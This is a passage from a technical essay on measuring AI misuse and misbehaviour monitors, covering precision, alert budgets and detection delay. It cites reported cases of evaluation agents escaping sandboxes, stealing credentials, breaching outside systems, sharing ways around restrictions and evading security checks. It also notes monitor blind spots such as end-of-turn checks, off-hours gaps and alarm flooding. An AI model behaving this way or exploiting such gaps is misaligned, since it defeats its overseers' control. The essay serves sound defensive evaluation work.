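The second and third figures depend on the fifth recommendation, which is the hardest for outsiders to check. If the purpose is explicit in most synthetic attacks, a system could score high on both figures and still miss careful attackers.

Evaluating a multi-purpose monitor also requires separate figures for each harm type, which takes up reviewers' time. If a test used 100 synthetic cases for each of 11 harm types, all in monitored deployments, and the system sent 76% of them to review, reviewers would receive 836 test cases. The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are tests, because they might read those more carefully than real ones. A company with few reviewers may have to spread the test over several months or use fewer cases for the less severe harms.

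## Measuring precision when many harm types share one alert queue

Reviewers spend most of their time on flags from live traffic, where true cases are rare. A monitor that wrongly flags only a tiny fraction of harmless conversations can still fill their queue with false alarms, because almost all conversations are harmless. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that false alarms limit an intrusion detector's usefulness more than misses do. The same base-rate calculation applies separately to each harm type that an AI monitor covers.

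### Working out precision from prevalence

With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*, a monitor correctly flags a share *rp* of all conversations and wrongly flags a share *f*(1 − *p*). Precision is therefore *rp*/(*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), which is often easier to use as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *r*/*f*.

The first factor is the odds that a conversation is a true case before anyone looks at it. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how much a flag multiplies those odds.

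Take a service with 10 million conversations a day and a monitor with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each flag multiplies the odds by 900, which is plenty for a common harm and far too little for a very rare one:

| | Harm in 1 of 1,000 conversations | Harm in 1 of 1,000,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| True cases per day | 10,000 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 9 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 10,000 |
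| Precision | 47% | 0.09% |

Even with 100% recall, the monitor's precision on the rarer harm would be only 0.1%. For half of its flags for that harm to be correct, the monitor could raise no more than one false alarm per 1.1 million harmless conversations.

Axelsson reached the same conclusion using the example of a small computer installation that logs a million audit records a day and has two intrusions, each leaving ten records. If a detector finds every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, its precision is 66%. Cutting recall to 70% lowers precision only to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson acknowledges that his model treats all intrusions as one kind, although some are harder to detect than others.

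Precision looks higher on test sets than it would in practice because test sets contain so many true cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They also calculated the precision of their own detectors at lower rates. One detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks, and 0.4% when 0.1% were.

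Precision also depended on the choice of harmless sessions. At the 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard look-alikes. Reports of precision therefore need to include the prevalence and describe the harmless items used.

Some recent benchmarks state a prevalence, but it may be too high for most services. *StepShield* (2026), which tests monitors of misbehaving agents, reports 60% precision for a model-based monitor at a base rate of 8.1%, which it calls realistic. The monitor's recall is 95.4% and its false-positive rate is 5.6%, so its precision would be 1.7% if 1 in 1,000 agent runs went wrong. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8%, an estimate for malicious user requests, as the closest available stand-in for the rate of model misbehaviour, and counts a monitor as informative only if its precision is at least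 70%. A monitor with exactly 70% precision at that rate would have 2.6% precision at 1 in 1,000. If evaluators publish recall and the false-positive rate for each harm type, readers can calculate precision at their own prevalence.

### How false alarms add up across harm types

Suppose the monitor has a separate detector for each of 11 harm types, and each detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a given harmless conversation is

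1 − (1 − 0.001)¹¹ = 1.09%,

or about 109,000 of the 10 million conversations a day. With a detector for each of the 400 risk categories that Kang and colleagues extracted from written policies, the share would be 33%. To keep the total for 11 types at 0.1%, each detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%.

Detectors that share a model or the same activations rarely make independent errors. For example, a crime novelist's draft may trigger the detectors for violence, fraud and weapons at once. If each of *k* detectors has a false positive rate of *f*, and a wrongly flagged conversation triggers *m* of them on average, the share of harmless conversations with at least one flag is *kf*/*m*. With 11 detectors and a false positive rate of 0.1%, that share is 1.1% if the errors never overlap, 0.5% if *m* is 2.2, and 0.1% if all 11 detectors make the same mistakes. Independent errors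 would also give about 1.1%, so assuming independence comes close to the worst case.

Overlap reduces the work only if the queue shows each conversation once. If each detector's flags go to a different specialist team, the teams still receive a combined total of about 110,000 false alarms a day, however much the detectors overlap. Overlap also concentrates the false alarms on fewer users, because a person who sets off one detector is likely to set off several. Evaluators can measure the overlap by running every detector on the same sample of harmless traffic and counting both flags and flagged conversations.

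### What pooled precision hides

Pooled precision is the share of all flags that are correct, so it mostly reflects the harm types with the most flags. Suppose the detector for a common harm raises 18,990 flags a day, of which 9,000 are correct, and the detector for a rare harm raises 100, of which one is correct. Pooled precision is 47.2%, close to the 47.4% for the common harm alone, so it doesn't reveal that 99% of the rare harm's flags are wrong.

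Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions, is a rare live example. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) checked about 111 posts for each of nine harm labels. They counted a label as correct if the post was harmful in any way, even if another label would have fit better.

| Label | Posts with this label in the 2025 data | Precision |
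|---|---|---|
| Porn | 7,360,828 | 100% |
| Sexual | 2,243,593 | 85.6% |
| Nudity | 271,246 | 93.7% |
| Rude | 219,712 | 50.9% |
| Sexual art | 134,942 | 95.5% |
| Graphic media | 93,788 | 80.2% |
| Intolerant | 38,021 | 66.7% |
| Threat | 11,640 | 89.2% |
| Self-harm | 10,187 | 91.9% |

Singh and colleagues report an overall precision of 83.7%, but their sample gives each label about the same weight. Weighting the labels by how often Bluesky used them raises the figure to about 95%, because seven in ten labels used are "porn". If every "threat" and "self-harm" label were wrong, the weighted figure would fall by only 0.2 points.

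The scores for "rude" and "intolerant" are low partly because most of those posts were replies, and the annotators didn't see the posts being replied to. Bluesky's moderators, who apply these two labels by hand, may have had that context. With about 111 posts per label, the margin of error is also as high as nine percentage points. Even so, 50.9% and 100% are too far apart for a single figure to describe both.

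### Dividing one alert budget

The alert budget depends on how fast people can read. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) calculates it as

items reviewed per day = moderators × items per hour × hours per day / reviewers per item.

If 50 moderators each read 20 items an hour for six hours a day, and two people check each item, they can handle 3,000 flags a day. That is 0.03% of 10 million conversations, so the combined false-positive rate for all harm types has to stay below 0.03%.

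The evaluator can then measure each type's recall at a given number of flags. Suppose the service has 10,000 fraud cases and ten cases of biological misuse a day. The 1,000 conversations with the highest fraud scores contain 900 true cases, the next 1,000 contain 700, and the next 1,000 contain 500. For biological misuse, the same three groups contain six, two and one. The budget of 3,000 flags could be split like this:

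| Fraud flags | Biological flags | Fraud cases caught | Biological cases caught | Pooled precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 2,100 | 0 | 70% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 6 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 900 | 8 | 30% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 9 | 0.3% |

Sorting the queue by the probability of harm produces the first row, which has the highest pooled precision but catches no biological misuse. Moving 1,000 flags from fraud to biology misses 500 more fraud cases and catches six more biological ones, which is worthwhile if missing a biological case is more than 83 times as bad as missing a fraud case. Moving another 1,000 misses 700 more fraud cases and catches two more biological ones, so a biological miss would have to be more than 350 times as bad. Someone who considers it 100 times as bad should choose the second row. In general, thresholds are best when the last flag of each type prevents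 the same expected harm, which is the severity of the harm multiplied by the chance that the flag is right.

Few people can defend an exact severity for a harm type, just as few can defend an exact recall weight. An operator can instead reserve enough of the budget for each severe harm type to reach a minimum recall, then use the rest for the highest-ranked alerts of the other types.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) derives a different rule, which maximises the number of correct decisions under a fixed review budget by sending people the items whose probability of being positive is closest to 50%. This works well if all errors matter equally, but in a shared safety queue it would always put a conversation with a 50% chance of fraud ahead of one with a 1% chance of a biological attack.

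If reviewers had time for every flag, the thresholds would depend only on the costs of the two errors. With *M* as the cost of a miss, *A* as the cost of a false alarm and *q* as the chance that an item is a true case, flagging is worthwhile when

*q* > *A*/(*A* + *M*).

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being a true case.

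The same comparison gives the lowest precision at which a response does more good than harm. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) calculates this for a monitor that interrupts a model's reasoning when it flags a likely error. Interrupting Meta's Llama-3.1-8B often spoiled correct reasoning, so the monitor needed a precision of 56% to 59% to improve accuracy. For another model, more than 70% of the interruptions could be false alarms and the monitor would still help. A multi-purpose monitor's responses differ at least as much in the damage a false alarm does. Showing a crisis-line number to someone who didn't need it does little damage, but freezing an innocent customer's account can do a lot.

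### Why AUROC says little about a tight budget

A budget of 0.03% covers only the first 0.03% of the ROC curve's width, which can contribute at most 0.0003 to the AUROC. A monitor that caught nothing within the budget could therefore still have an AUROC of 0.9997.

Abbasi and colleagues found two monitors with nearly equal AUROCs but very different precision. They ran AlignmentCheck, an instruction Meta released for monitoring agents, on two language models. On recorded agent runs, the AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Using the instruction's own flagging rule, both versions caught about nine in ten hijacked runs, but the Llama version flagged 17.3% of the harmless runs and the Claude version flagged 3.8%. If 2% of runs were hijacked, precision would be 9.6% for the Llama version and 32% for the Claude version.

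Recall at a fixed false-positive rate avoids this problem. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) prefer it to F1 in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* because F1 changes with prevalence. They allow monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which is fine for comparing monitors but would allow up to a million false alarms a day on the service described above. A deployment test needs to set the limit at the number of false alarms the operator can handle.

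Some monitors can't meet a tight limit at any threshold because their scores are too coarse. If a monitor rates conversations from 1 to 10 and gives 1% of harmless ones a 10, the operator must either flag at least 1% of harmless conversations or flag nothing. Pramod and colleagues average several ratings of the same item, which gives intermediate scores and therefore more thresholds to choose from.

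### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Few companies publish what reviewers found behind an AI monitor's flags. Snowflake, a data company, has done so for a detector of dangerous activity by AI agents, which it built and tested on its own internal records. The detector is designed to detect people using agents for cyber misuse, so it covers only one of the harm types a multi-purpose monitor would need to cover. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions, including the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

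| Result of review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision is 3.4% counting only the confirmed sessions, and would rise to 8% if all 28 unresolved sessions were also true cases. Most false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence could replace knowledge of the context. The confirmed cases included agents that had gone beyond what their users asked for, as well as deliberate misuse by people. Other controls had blocked some of these attempts.

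This is a company's account of its own detector, and Snowflake says the results don't represent accuracy in production. The reviewers applied a conservative standard, and a software company's internal records probably contain more security work than most customers' do. Snowflake also doesn't report how many sessions the detector read, so readers can't calculate its false-positive rate. With 561 false alarms, the rate would be about 0.06% if the detector read a million sessions, but over 9% if it read 6,000.

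### Live precision on large platforms

Social media companies publish far more about precision than AI companies do. Like AI monitors, their automated systems search large volumes of mostly harmless material for many kinds of harm, although social media posts differ from chatbot conversations.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta removed less than 1% of all content and wrongly removed less than 0.1%. Both sets of figures are accurate, but the 0.1% sounds much better because it divides the mistakes by everything people posted. The two platforms carry hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. Precision can change suddenly. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives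 in late 2025.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items. For the second half, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports 112 million removals, with 97.6% of the automated decisions later confirmed as accurate. The later total includes comments for the first time, so the drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the systems got worse. The headline figures from Meta and TikTok pool all harm types, so they may hide differences like those on Bluesky.

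The figures are also hard to compare because the law leaves "accuracy" undefined. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by staff at Meta, points out that a platform could count a removal as accurate unless someone successfully appealed it. The platform could then raise its reported accuracy just by granting fewer appeals. Having people check a random sample of removals avoids this problem.

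Successful appeals are more useful as a minimum count of mistakes. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, promises that at most 3% of removals will be wrong, and later reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. If those reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform has broken its promise, however few people appealed. That conclusion would fail only if more than 36% of the reversals were mistakes. This argument requires that the reversals come from the same million removals and that the platform judge appeals by the original evidence and rules. Agarwal and colleagues also insist on a separate check for each harm type, since pooled counts could hide a broken promise in one of them.

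Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives figures for a rough version of this check. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.36 million (4.8%) after further review. If the reinstated videos were all mistaken removals from that quarter, precision was at most 95.2%. The European figures cover other material and a longer period, so this doesn't contradict them.

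### Reviewers and people wrongly flagged

A reviewer who reads 100 flags a day at a precision of 0.09% will see a true case about once every 11 working days. Axelsson thought that operators would learn to ignore such a system, even if they had enough time to investigate every alarm. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, ships and paper mills suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. He also mentions an old observation that a burglar should try to get past an alarm during normal operating hours, because staff who are used to false alarms are less likely to react if he triggers it. An attacker could create similar conditions for an AI monitor by flooding it with harmless requests that look suspicious. If reviewers become careless, they will miss real cases that the monitor flagged, and the monitor's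 measured recall won't reflect those misses.

False alarms also tend to affect the same kinds of people. Snowflake's detector mostly flagged engineers doing their jobs. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found that 38% of tweets in the top 0.5% by hate score were offensive but didn't attack a protected group. Posts by people who swear a lot are therefore likely to reach the front of the queue. An evaluator can sort false alarms by topic, language and type of user to look for such patterns.

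People can appeal if they know that a platform has acted against them. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the European Commission, report that users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act and platforms reversed about 30% of them. Independent dispute bodies, which hear complaints that platforms have rejected, overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. These complaints were probably stronger than most, but the figure suggests that platforms leave many mistakes uncorrected. Appeals give less protection to groups that use them less often. If a reviewer reads someone's chatbot conversation and dismisses the alert, that person may never learn of the review and so has nothing to appeal.

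### When a second check follows

Low precision matters less if a flag only triggers a second check that takes few resources. A second check that keeps 90% of the true cases and 1% of the false alarms multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by another 90, provided that its errors are independent of the monitor's. For the harm found in 1 of 1,000 conversations, precision rises from 47% to 99%. For the harm found in one of a million, it rises from 0.09% to 7.5%, and the queue shrinks from 10,009 flags a day to 108, which a small team can read. The second check also misses one in ten of the true cases that the monitor flagged, the kind of loss that Canale measured in automated triage.

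Cost is the main argument for a first stage with many false alarms. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of fast models that screen web traffic, estimates that checking ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year with one of its models and $614,000 with another. If the first stage wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and a person spends five minutes reviewing each one at $30 an hour, the false alarms would cost about $9 million a year. A second automated check costing a few cents per item would remove most of that expense.

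*Agentic Security* (2026) shows that a second check doesn't improve precision when it repeats all of the first one's errors, because its likelihood ratio falls to 1. According to the paper, this tends to happen when both checks use the same family of model with different instructions. An evaluator should therefore measure the second check on the first one's false alarms, because a random sample of harmless traffic would make it look better than it is.

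A second check can also increase the number of people wronged while improving precision. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a defence for AI tools on 5,000 requests. A model reviewed some of the requests that would otherwise have gone to people, and it could refuse them itself. The share of traffic that people had to review fell from 68.5% to 38.6%, and the precision of automatic refusals rose from 54.9% to 95.3%. But the system automatically refused far more requests, including 72 harmless ones, up from 23. About 70% of the test requests were malicious. If only 1 in 1,000 had been, the precision of automatic refusals would have been under 1%.

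In live use, the second check may clear only some of the false alarms. *SIRF* (2026), a company's account of its own risk-control system, describes a model that re-examines whatever a simpler detector has flagged. The model acts on its own only when it is very confident. It escalates about 10% of the flagged traffic and releases about 20% of the original false positives. The remaining items are handled as they would have been without the model. The company gives only relative figures, so outsiders can't calculate the precision before or after the second check.

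Another way to get a second check is to wait for more evidence about the same user. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes this as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring them, which makes the detector useless. For a user with a one-in-a-million chance of being an attacker, one flag from a monitor with a likelihood ratio of 900 raises the chance to 0.09%, and a second, independent flag raises it to 45%. But waiting gives a real attacker more time, and repeated flags may not be independent. A nurse who often asks about lethal doses may set off the same false alarm every time, so repeated flags of one kind are weaker evidence than independent ones.

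## Measuring how early a monitor raises the alarm

Waiting for a second flag makes an alarm more reliable but also later. Detection delay, unlike recall and precision, measures this lateness. It is the time, or number of steps, from the start of a case to a specified response.

### Where the clock starts and stops

An evaluator can time an incident at six points:

- Start: the first forbidden action or harmful message.
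- First detectable evidence: the moment when the monitor's inputs first contain something that could reveal the case.
- Flag: the monitor marks the item.
- Human review: a person starts reading.
- Action: a person or program pauses the run, blocks the account or revokes a password.
- Containment: the harm can no longer continue or spread.

The time a monitor takes to flag harmful activity after evidence appears measures the monitor itself. Any delay before that depends on what the monitor can read. For example, if a fraud ring splits its work among several accounts, the pattern may not appear until the third account joins, and a better classifier wouldn't flag it before then.

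The stages after the flag can take much longer than the flag itself. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives times for 19 July, when agents in a security evaluation broke into OpenAI's own research systems:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual account activity |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys |
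| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a host machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs |
| 00:55 the next day | Responders delete the administrator account |

Responders began to act five and a half hours after the alert, and the agents read all 956 secrets during that time. A delay measured only up to the alert does not include those hours.

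The measured delay depends just as much on which event counts as the start. That alert came just over eight days after Hugging Face's systems first returned confidential data to the agents. It came eleven and a half days after the agents reached the internet on 8 July, and almost 54 days after they first used Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, to contact outside computers.

Public health agencies face the same problem with disease outbreaks. A 2004 report for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, measures timeliness from exposure to the start of a public health intervention. It lists eight points in between: first symptoms, the behaviour that follows (such as buying medicine), the recording of that behaviour, the processing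 of the records, their arrival at the health agency, the use of detection software, the automated alert and the start of an investigation.

Buehler and colleagues start the timeline at exposure so that evaluators can compare data sources. Medicine sales may rise days before laboratories confirm a disease, and an evaluation misses that advantage if it starts timing when the data arrive. It would also miss the advantage of a probe that reads a model's activations as it works over a tool that reads network logs an hour later. Buehler and colleagues accept that measuring all ten points on the timeline may be impractical, but evaluators can still compare systems if they measure the same intervals each time.

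### How often the monitor looks

Part of the delay comes from how often the monitor runs. If it runs every 30 minutes and evidence appears at a random moment, an average of 15 minutes passes before the monitor reads it.

According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's model-based reviewer checks frontier training runs and internal coding agents at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Checks during a turn matter because a turn can be long. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI describes one that spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then uploaded its work to GitHub, a code-sharing site. If this all happened in one turn, an end-of-turn reviewer would have checked the search only after the upload.

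Some systems measure delay from the end of the agent's work. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes an earlier OpenAI monitor that rated interactions within 30 minutes of their completion. If an agent works for ten hours and does something forbidden at the end of the first hour, a flag raised 30 minutes after the session ends meets that target but comes nine and a half hours after the act.

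Reviewers' working hours also add delay. If reviewers work from 9:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, 73% of flags that arrive at random times arrive outside those hours. Averaged over the whole week, a flag waits about 14.5 hours for a reviewer to start work, and one that arrives on Friday at 18:00 waits 63 hours. For the traffic that OpenAI covers only in office hours, cutting the monitor's own delay from 15 minutes to one minute would shorten the average wait for review very little.

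### A different deadline for each harm type

How early is early enough depends on the harm. The same is true of disease reporting, where timeliness can vary by disease and by the intended use of the data, as Jajosky and Groseclose (2004), in *Evaluation of reporting timeliness of public health surveillance systems for infectious diseases*, point out. Rough deadlines for an AI monitor might look like this:

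| Case | What sets the deadline | Deadline for action |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is about to delete a customer's database | Nobody can undo the command | Before the command runs |
| A user describes a plan for suicide | The user may leave the conversation | Before the next reply |
| An agent escapes its sandbox | It needs time to find and attack other systems | Minutes to hours |
| A group runs a fraud campaign | Losses grow as more messages go out | Days |

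If a fraud campaign sends 1,000 emails a day for ten days, containing it at the end of day two prevents 80% of them. But containment after a minute is too late for an agent that deletes a database in five seconds. The deadline can also vary within one harm type. A weapons project may run for months, which leaves time to investigate the account, but a single answer with a dangerous recipe does its damage as soon as the user reads it.

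A monitor has to check an irreversible action before it happens. Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. OpenAI's monitors on training runs work asynchronously, according to Diario TI. They read what the agent has done while it keeps working, so they can limit the damage from an action but can't prevent it.

The monitor's own deadline is shorter than the deadline for action:

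latest useful flag = time until serious harm − time needed to review and stop the activity.

In the Hugging Face incident, agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. If responders had needed five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, as they did on 19 July, a monitor would have had to flag the activity within about seven and a half hours for them to begin before the agents gained that access.

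### Why the average delay misleads

Suppose a monitor watches ten incidents. It flags seven of them after 1, 2, 5, 10, 30, 60 and 600 minutes, and never flags the other three.

The mean delay for the seven flagged incidents is 101 minutes, mostly because of the slowest one. If the monitor had missed that incident too, the mean would have fallen by more than 80%, to 18 minutes, even though the monitor would have been worse.

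The median is less sensitive to one extreme value, but it has the same flaw if it leaves out the misses. The median of the seven delays is 10 minutes, but this describes only the incidents the monitor caught. If the three misses count as infinitely long delays, the median of all ten is 45 minutes, halfway between 30 and 60.

Recall by deadline avoids this problem. For a deadline *d*,

*R*(*d*) = cases flagged within *d* / all cases.

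| Deadline | Incidents flagged, of 10 | Recall by deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 3 | 30% |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 40% |
| 1 hour | 6 | 60% |
| 24 hours | 7 | 70% |

Missed incidents stay in the denominator, so a monitor can't improve its score by missing the hard ones. Ordinary recall is the value in the last row, where the deadline no longer matters. This monitor catches 70% of incidents within a day but only 40% within 15 minutes, so whether it is good enough depends on how quickly responders need to know about a given harm.

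With ten incidents, the 95% interval around that 40% runs from 17% to 69%, so the evaluator also needs enough incidents for each deadline. It's best to set a separate deadline for each harm type before the test. A single deadline for all types would be too late for the deleted database and too strict for the fraud campaign. An evaluator who sets the deadlines afterwards can choose the ones that make the monitor look best.

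### Incidents that end before the answer is known

Sometimes an observation stops before anyone can tell how long the monitor would have taken. A server may crash, or the test may run out of time. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who leave a study, and they use time-to-event curves to deal with it. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, calculates the share of cases still unflagged at time *d* as

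*S*(*d*) = (1 − *f*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *f*₂/*n*₂) × …,

with one factor for each time up to *d* at which the monitor flagged something. Here *f* is the number of cases flagged at that time and *n* is the number still unflagged and under observation just before it. Recall by deadline is then 1 − *S*(*d*).

Suppose that server crashes ended observation of two of the three unflagged incidents in the example, one after 20 minutes and the other after 45, while the evaluator followed the third for the full day. After ten minutes, the monitor has flagged four of the ten incidents, so *S* is 0.6. After the first crash, five unflagged incidents remain under observation. The monitor flags one of them by minute 30, so *S* falls to 0.6 × 4/5 = 0.48. After the second crash, three remain, and the monitor flags one by minute 60, so *S* falls to 0.48 × 2/3 = 0.32. Estimated recall within an hour is therefore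 1 − 0.32, or 68%. Counting both interrupted incidents as misses would give 60%, and leaving them out would give 75%.

The estimate is fair only if the interruption had nothing to do with how hard the case was to detect, as with a random crash. If the run ended after 20 minutes because the agent had finished its attack, and the monitor had not raised an alarm by then, the evaluator should count a miss. Treating finished attacks as unfinished observations would overstate the monitor's performance, most of all on the fastest attacks.

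### Looking early by flagging everything

A monitor that flags every item from the beginning has a delay of zero and a recall of 100%. Even random alarms can look fairly prompt. If a program raises alarms at random moments, *λ* per hour on average, the chance that it raises at least one within *d* hours is

1 − *e*^(−*λd*).

At one alarm an hour, the program has a median delay of 42 minutes, slightly shorter than the example monitor's 45 minutes, even though it reads nothing. But it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms in every 1,000 hours of harmless agent work, so a delay figure needs a false-alarm rate next to it.

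Fawcett and Provost (1999), in *Activity Monitoring*, used the activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve, which plots detection delay against the false-alarm rate. It resembles a ROC curve, with delay in place of recall. The evaluator runs the monitor at many thresholds, each of which gives one point on the curve. For agents that run for hours, it makes sense to count false alarms per hour of harmless work, because a long run doesn't divide naturally into items.

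*Activity Monitoring* (Provost, 2001), a set of lecture slides, includes a phone-fraud log that shows what a monitor has to detect. The customer's calls come from New York City until 1:45 a.m. on 10 January 1995, when the first of three short calls comes from Boston. The slides label all three calls, made within five and a half minutes, as fraud. A detector that flags the account at the third call has a delay of just over five minutes. An alarm on 9 January would have been false, even though the fraud started the next day.

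Evaluators should count any alarm raised before a case starts as a false alarm, and measure the delay from the start of the case to the first alarm after it. If they instead recorded a premature alarm as a negative delay, one alarm ten hours early and another ten hours late would average out to a delay of zero, the same as perfect timing.

With false alarms counted in this way, the evaluator can compare monitors along the whole curve. Two monitors might give these results, with misses counted as infinitely late:

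| False alarms per 1,000 harmless agent-hours | Median delay, monitor A | Median delay, monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 100 | 2 minutes | 15 minutes |

Monitor A is much faster if the operator can tolerate many false alarms, and monitor B is faster otherwise. An operator with 5,000 agent-hours a day and room in its alert budget for 50 false alarms a day can tolerate ten per 1,000 agent-hours. At that rate, B is slightly better.

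*Generalized AMOC Curves For Evaluation and Improvement of Event Surveillance* (Jiang, Cooper and Neill, 2009) extends the standard curve to account for when the user starts investigating. The standard curve is the special case in which the user investigates at the first alert. If staff instead wait for a second alert, a monitor that flags at 5 and 120 minutes gets a response at 120 minutes, while one that flags at 20 and 25 minutes gets a response at 25. The standard curve would still favour the first monitor because its first alert comes earlier. The generalised curve is more useful for a real deployment, but it requires an accurate account of how staff respond, including at night.

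### Scoring an agent run step by step

To measure delay on recorded agent runs, annotators mark the first forbidden step in each run. The evaluator then shows the monitor the run one step at a time and notes when it first raises a flag. If the first forbidden step is step 12 and the monitor first flags the run at step 15, the delay is three steps. A flag at step 8 is a false alarm, even though the agent takes a forbidden step later.

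Hiding the later steps from the monitor is essential, because a monitor that reads the whole transcript may recognise step 12 as the start of an attack only after seeing the stolen password at step 30. *StepShield* is a benchmark that also scores when a monitor intervenes. It found 95.4% recall for a model-based monitor, but a monitor could reach that recall by flagging at the first forbidden step or at the last.

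An alarm's delay can be measured in steps or in minutes. Steps are convenient for comparing monitors, because they don't depend on how fast the computers were. But one step can be a file listing that takes a second or a program that runs for an hour, and responders need to know the delay in minutes. Evaluators can report both if the recordings include timestamps.

Finding the first forbidden step is often harder than timing the flag. In one of OpenAI's training runs, an agent couldn't reach a file it needed. On 12 May it left a note in Artifactory, the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It used a password that OpenAI had given it and exploited no vulnerability. Over the following weeks, such notes grew into a message board where agents shared ways of getting around restrictions. One annotator might mark the first note as the start, while another might choose 26 May,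 when agents used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. A flag on 20 May would be eight days late under the first label and a false alarm under the second.

Evaluators can handle this by marking both the earliest step that a reasonable annotator might call forbidden and the first step that clearly is. Flags between these two steps count neither as false alarms nor as late, and the evaluator reports how many there were. This also gives some credit to monitors that judge a sequence of actions, since they may have good grounds for a flag before any single step breaks a rule. OpenAI argues in its post on long-running models that checking individual actions is no longer enough to follow what an agent is trying to do.

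### OpenAI's replay and the September escape

OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring system by replaying recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident, which began in unmonitored evaluations, Business Today reports. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If responders had moved as fast as they did on 19 July, they would have begun stopping the runs about a day before the breach.

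Testing the new monitors on the incident that prompted them is a useful check, because OpenAI would have had to start again if they had failed. But the result is weak evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI strengthened the monitors after it knew what the agents had done. The company acknowledges a similar effect in a comparison of models. Monitors based on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more than those based on two related models, but Diario TI reports that part of the advantage came from instructions that OpenAI had optimised for Sol.

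One success is also weak evidence of how often the monitor would succeed. A monitor that caught only 5% of such incidents in time would still have a 5% chance of catching the one in the replay. The published results don't include the number of false alarms at the same settings, so outsiders can't place the replay on an activity-monitoring curve. Diario TI notes that no one has published an independent validation.

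A recording also can't show how the agents would have reacted to the new monitors. According to Metz and Stone of Bloomberg, a separate review by METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had tried to avoid automated security checks at both companies. They might have changed their methods if they had faced the new monitors.

It's also unclear which event the replay's times are measured from. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached an outside website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and Hugging Face's systems first returned confidential data at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert 30 minutes after that first contact would have come 76 hours before the breach, so "more than 30 hours" would be an odd way to describe it. The figure fits better with an escape late on 9 July, when an agent that had taken over its virtual machine got past the network controls.

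But by then other agents had already run code in a customer's workload at Modal, a cloud computing company. This appears to conflict with another OpenAI statement, quoted by The Tribune, that the warning would have let responders interrupt the activity "well before our models were able to access external services". Both statements can be true if "external services" means only Hugging Face, or if the real margin was much longer than 30 hours. Exact times for the escape and the simulated alert would settle the question.

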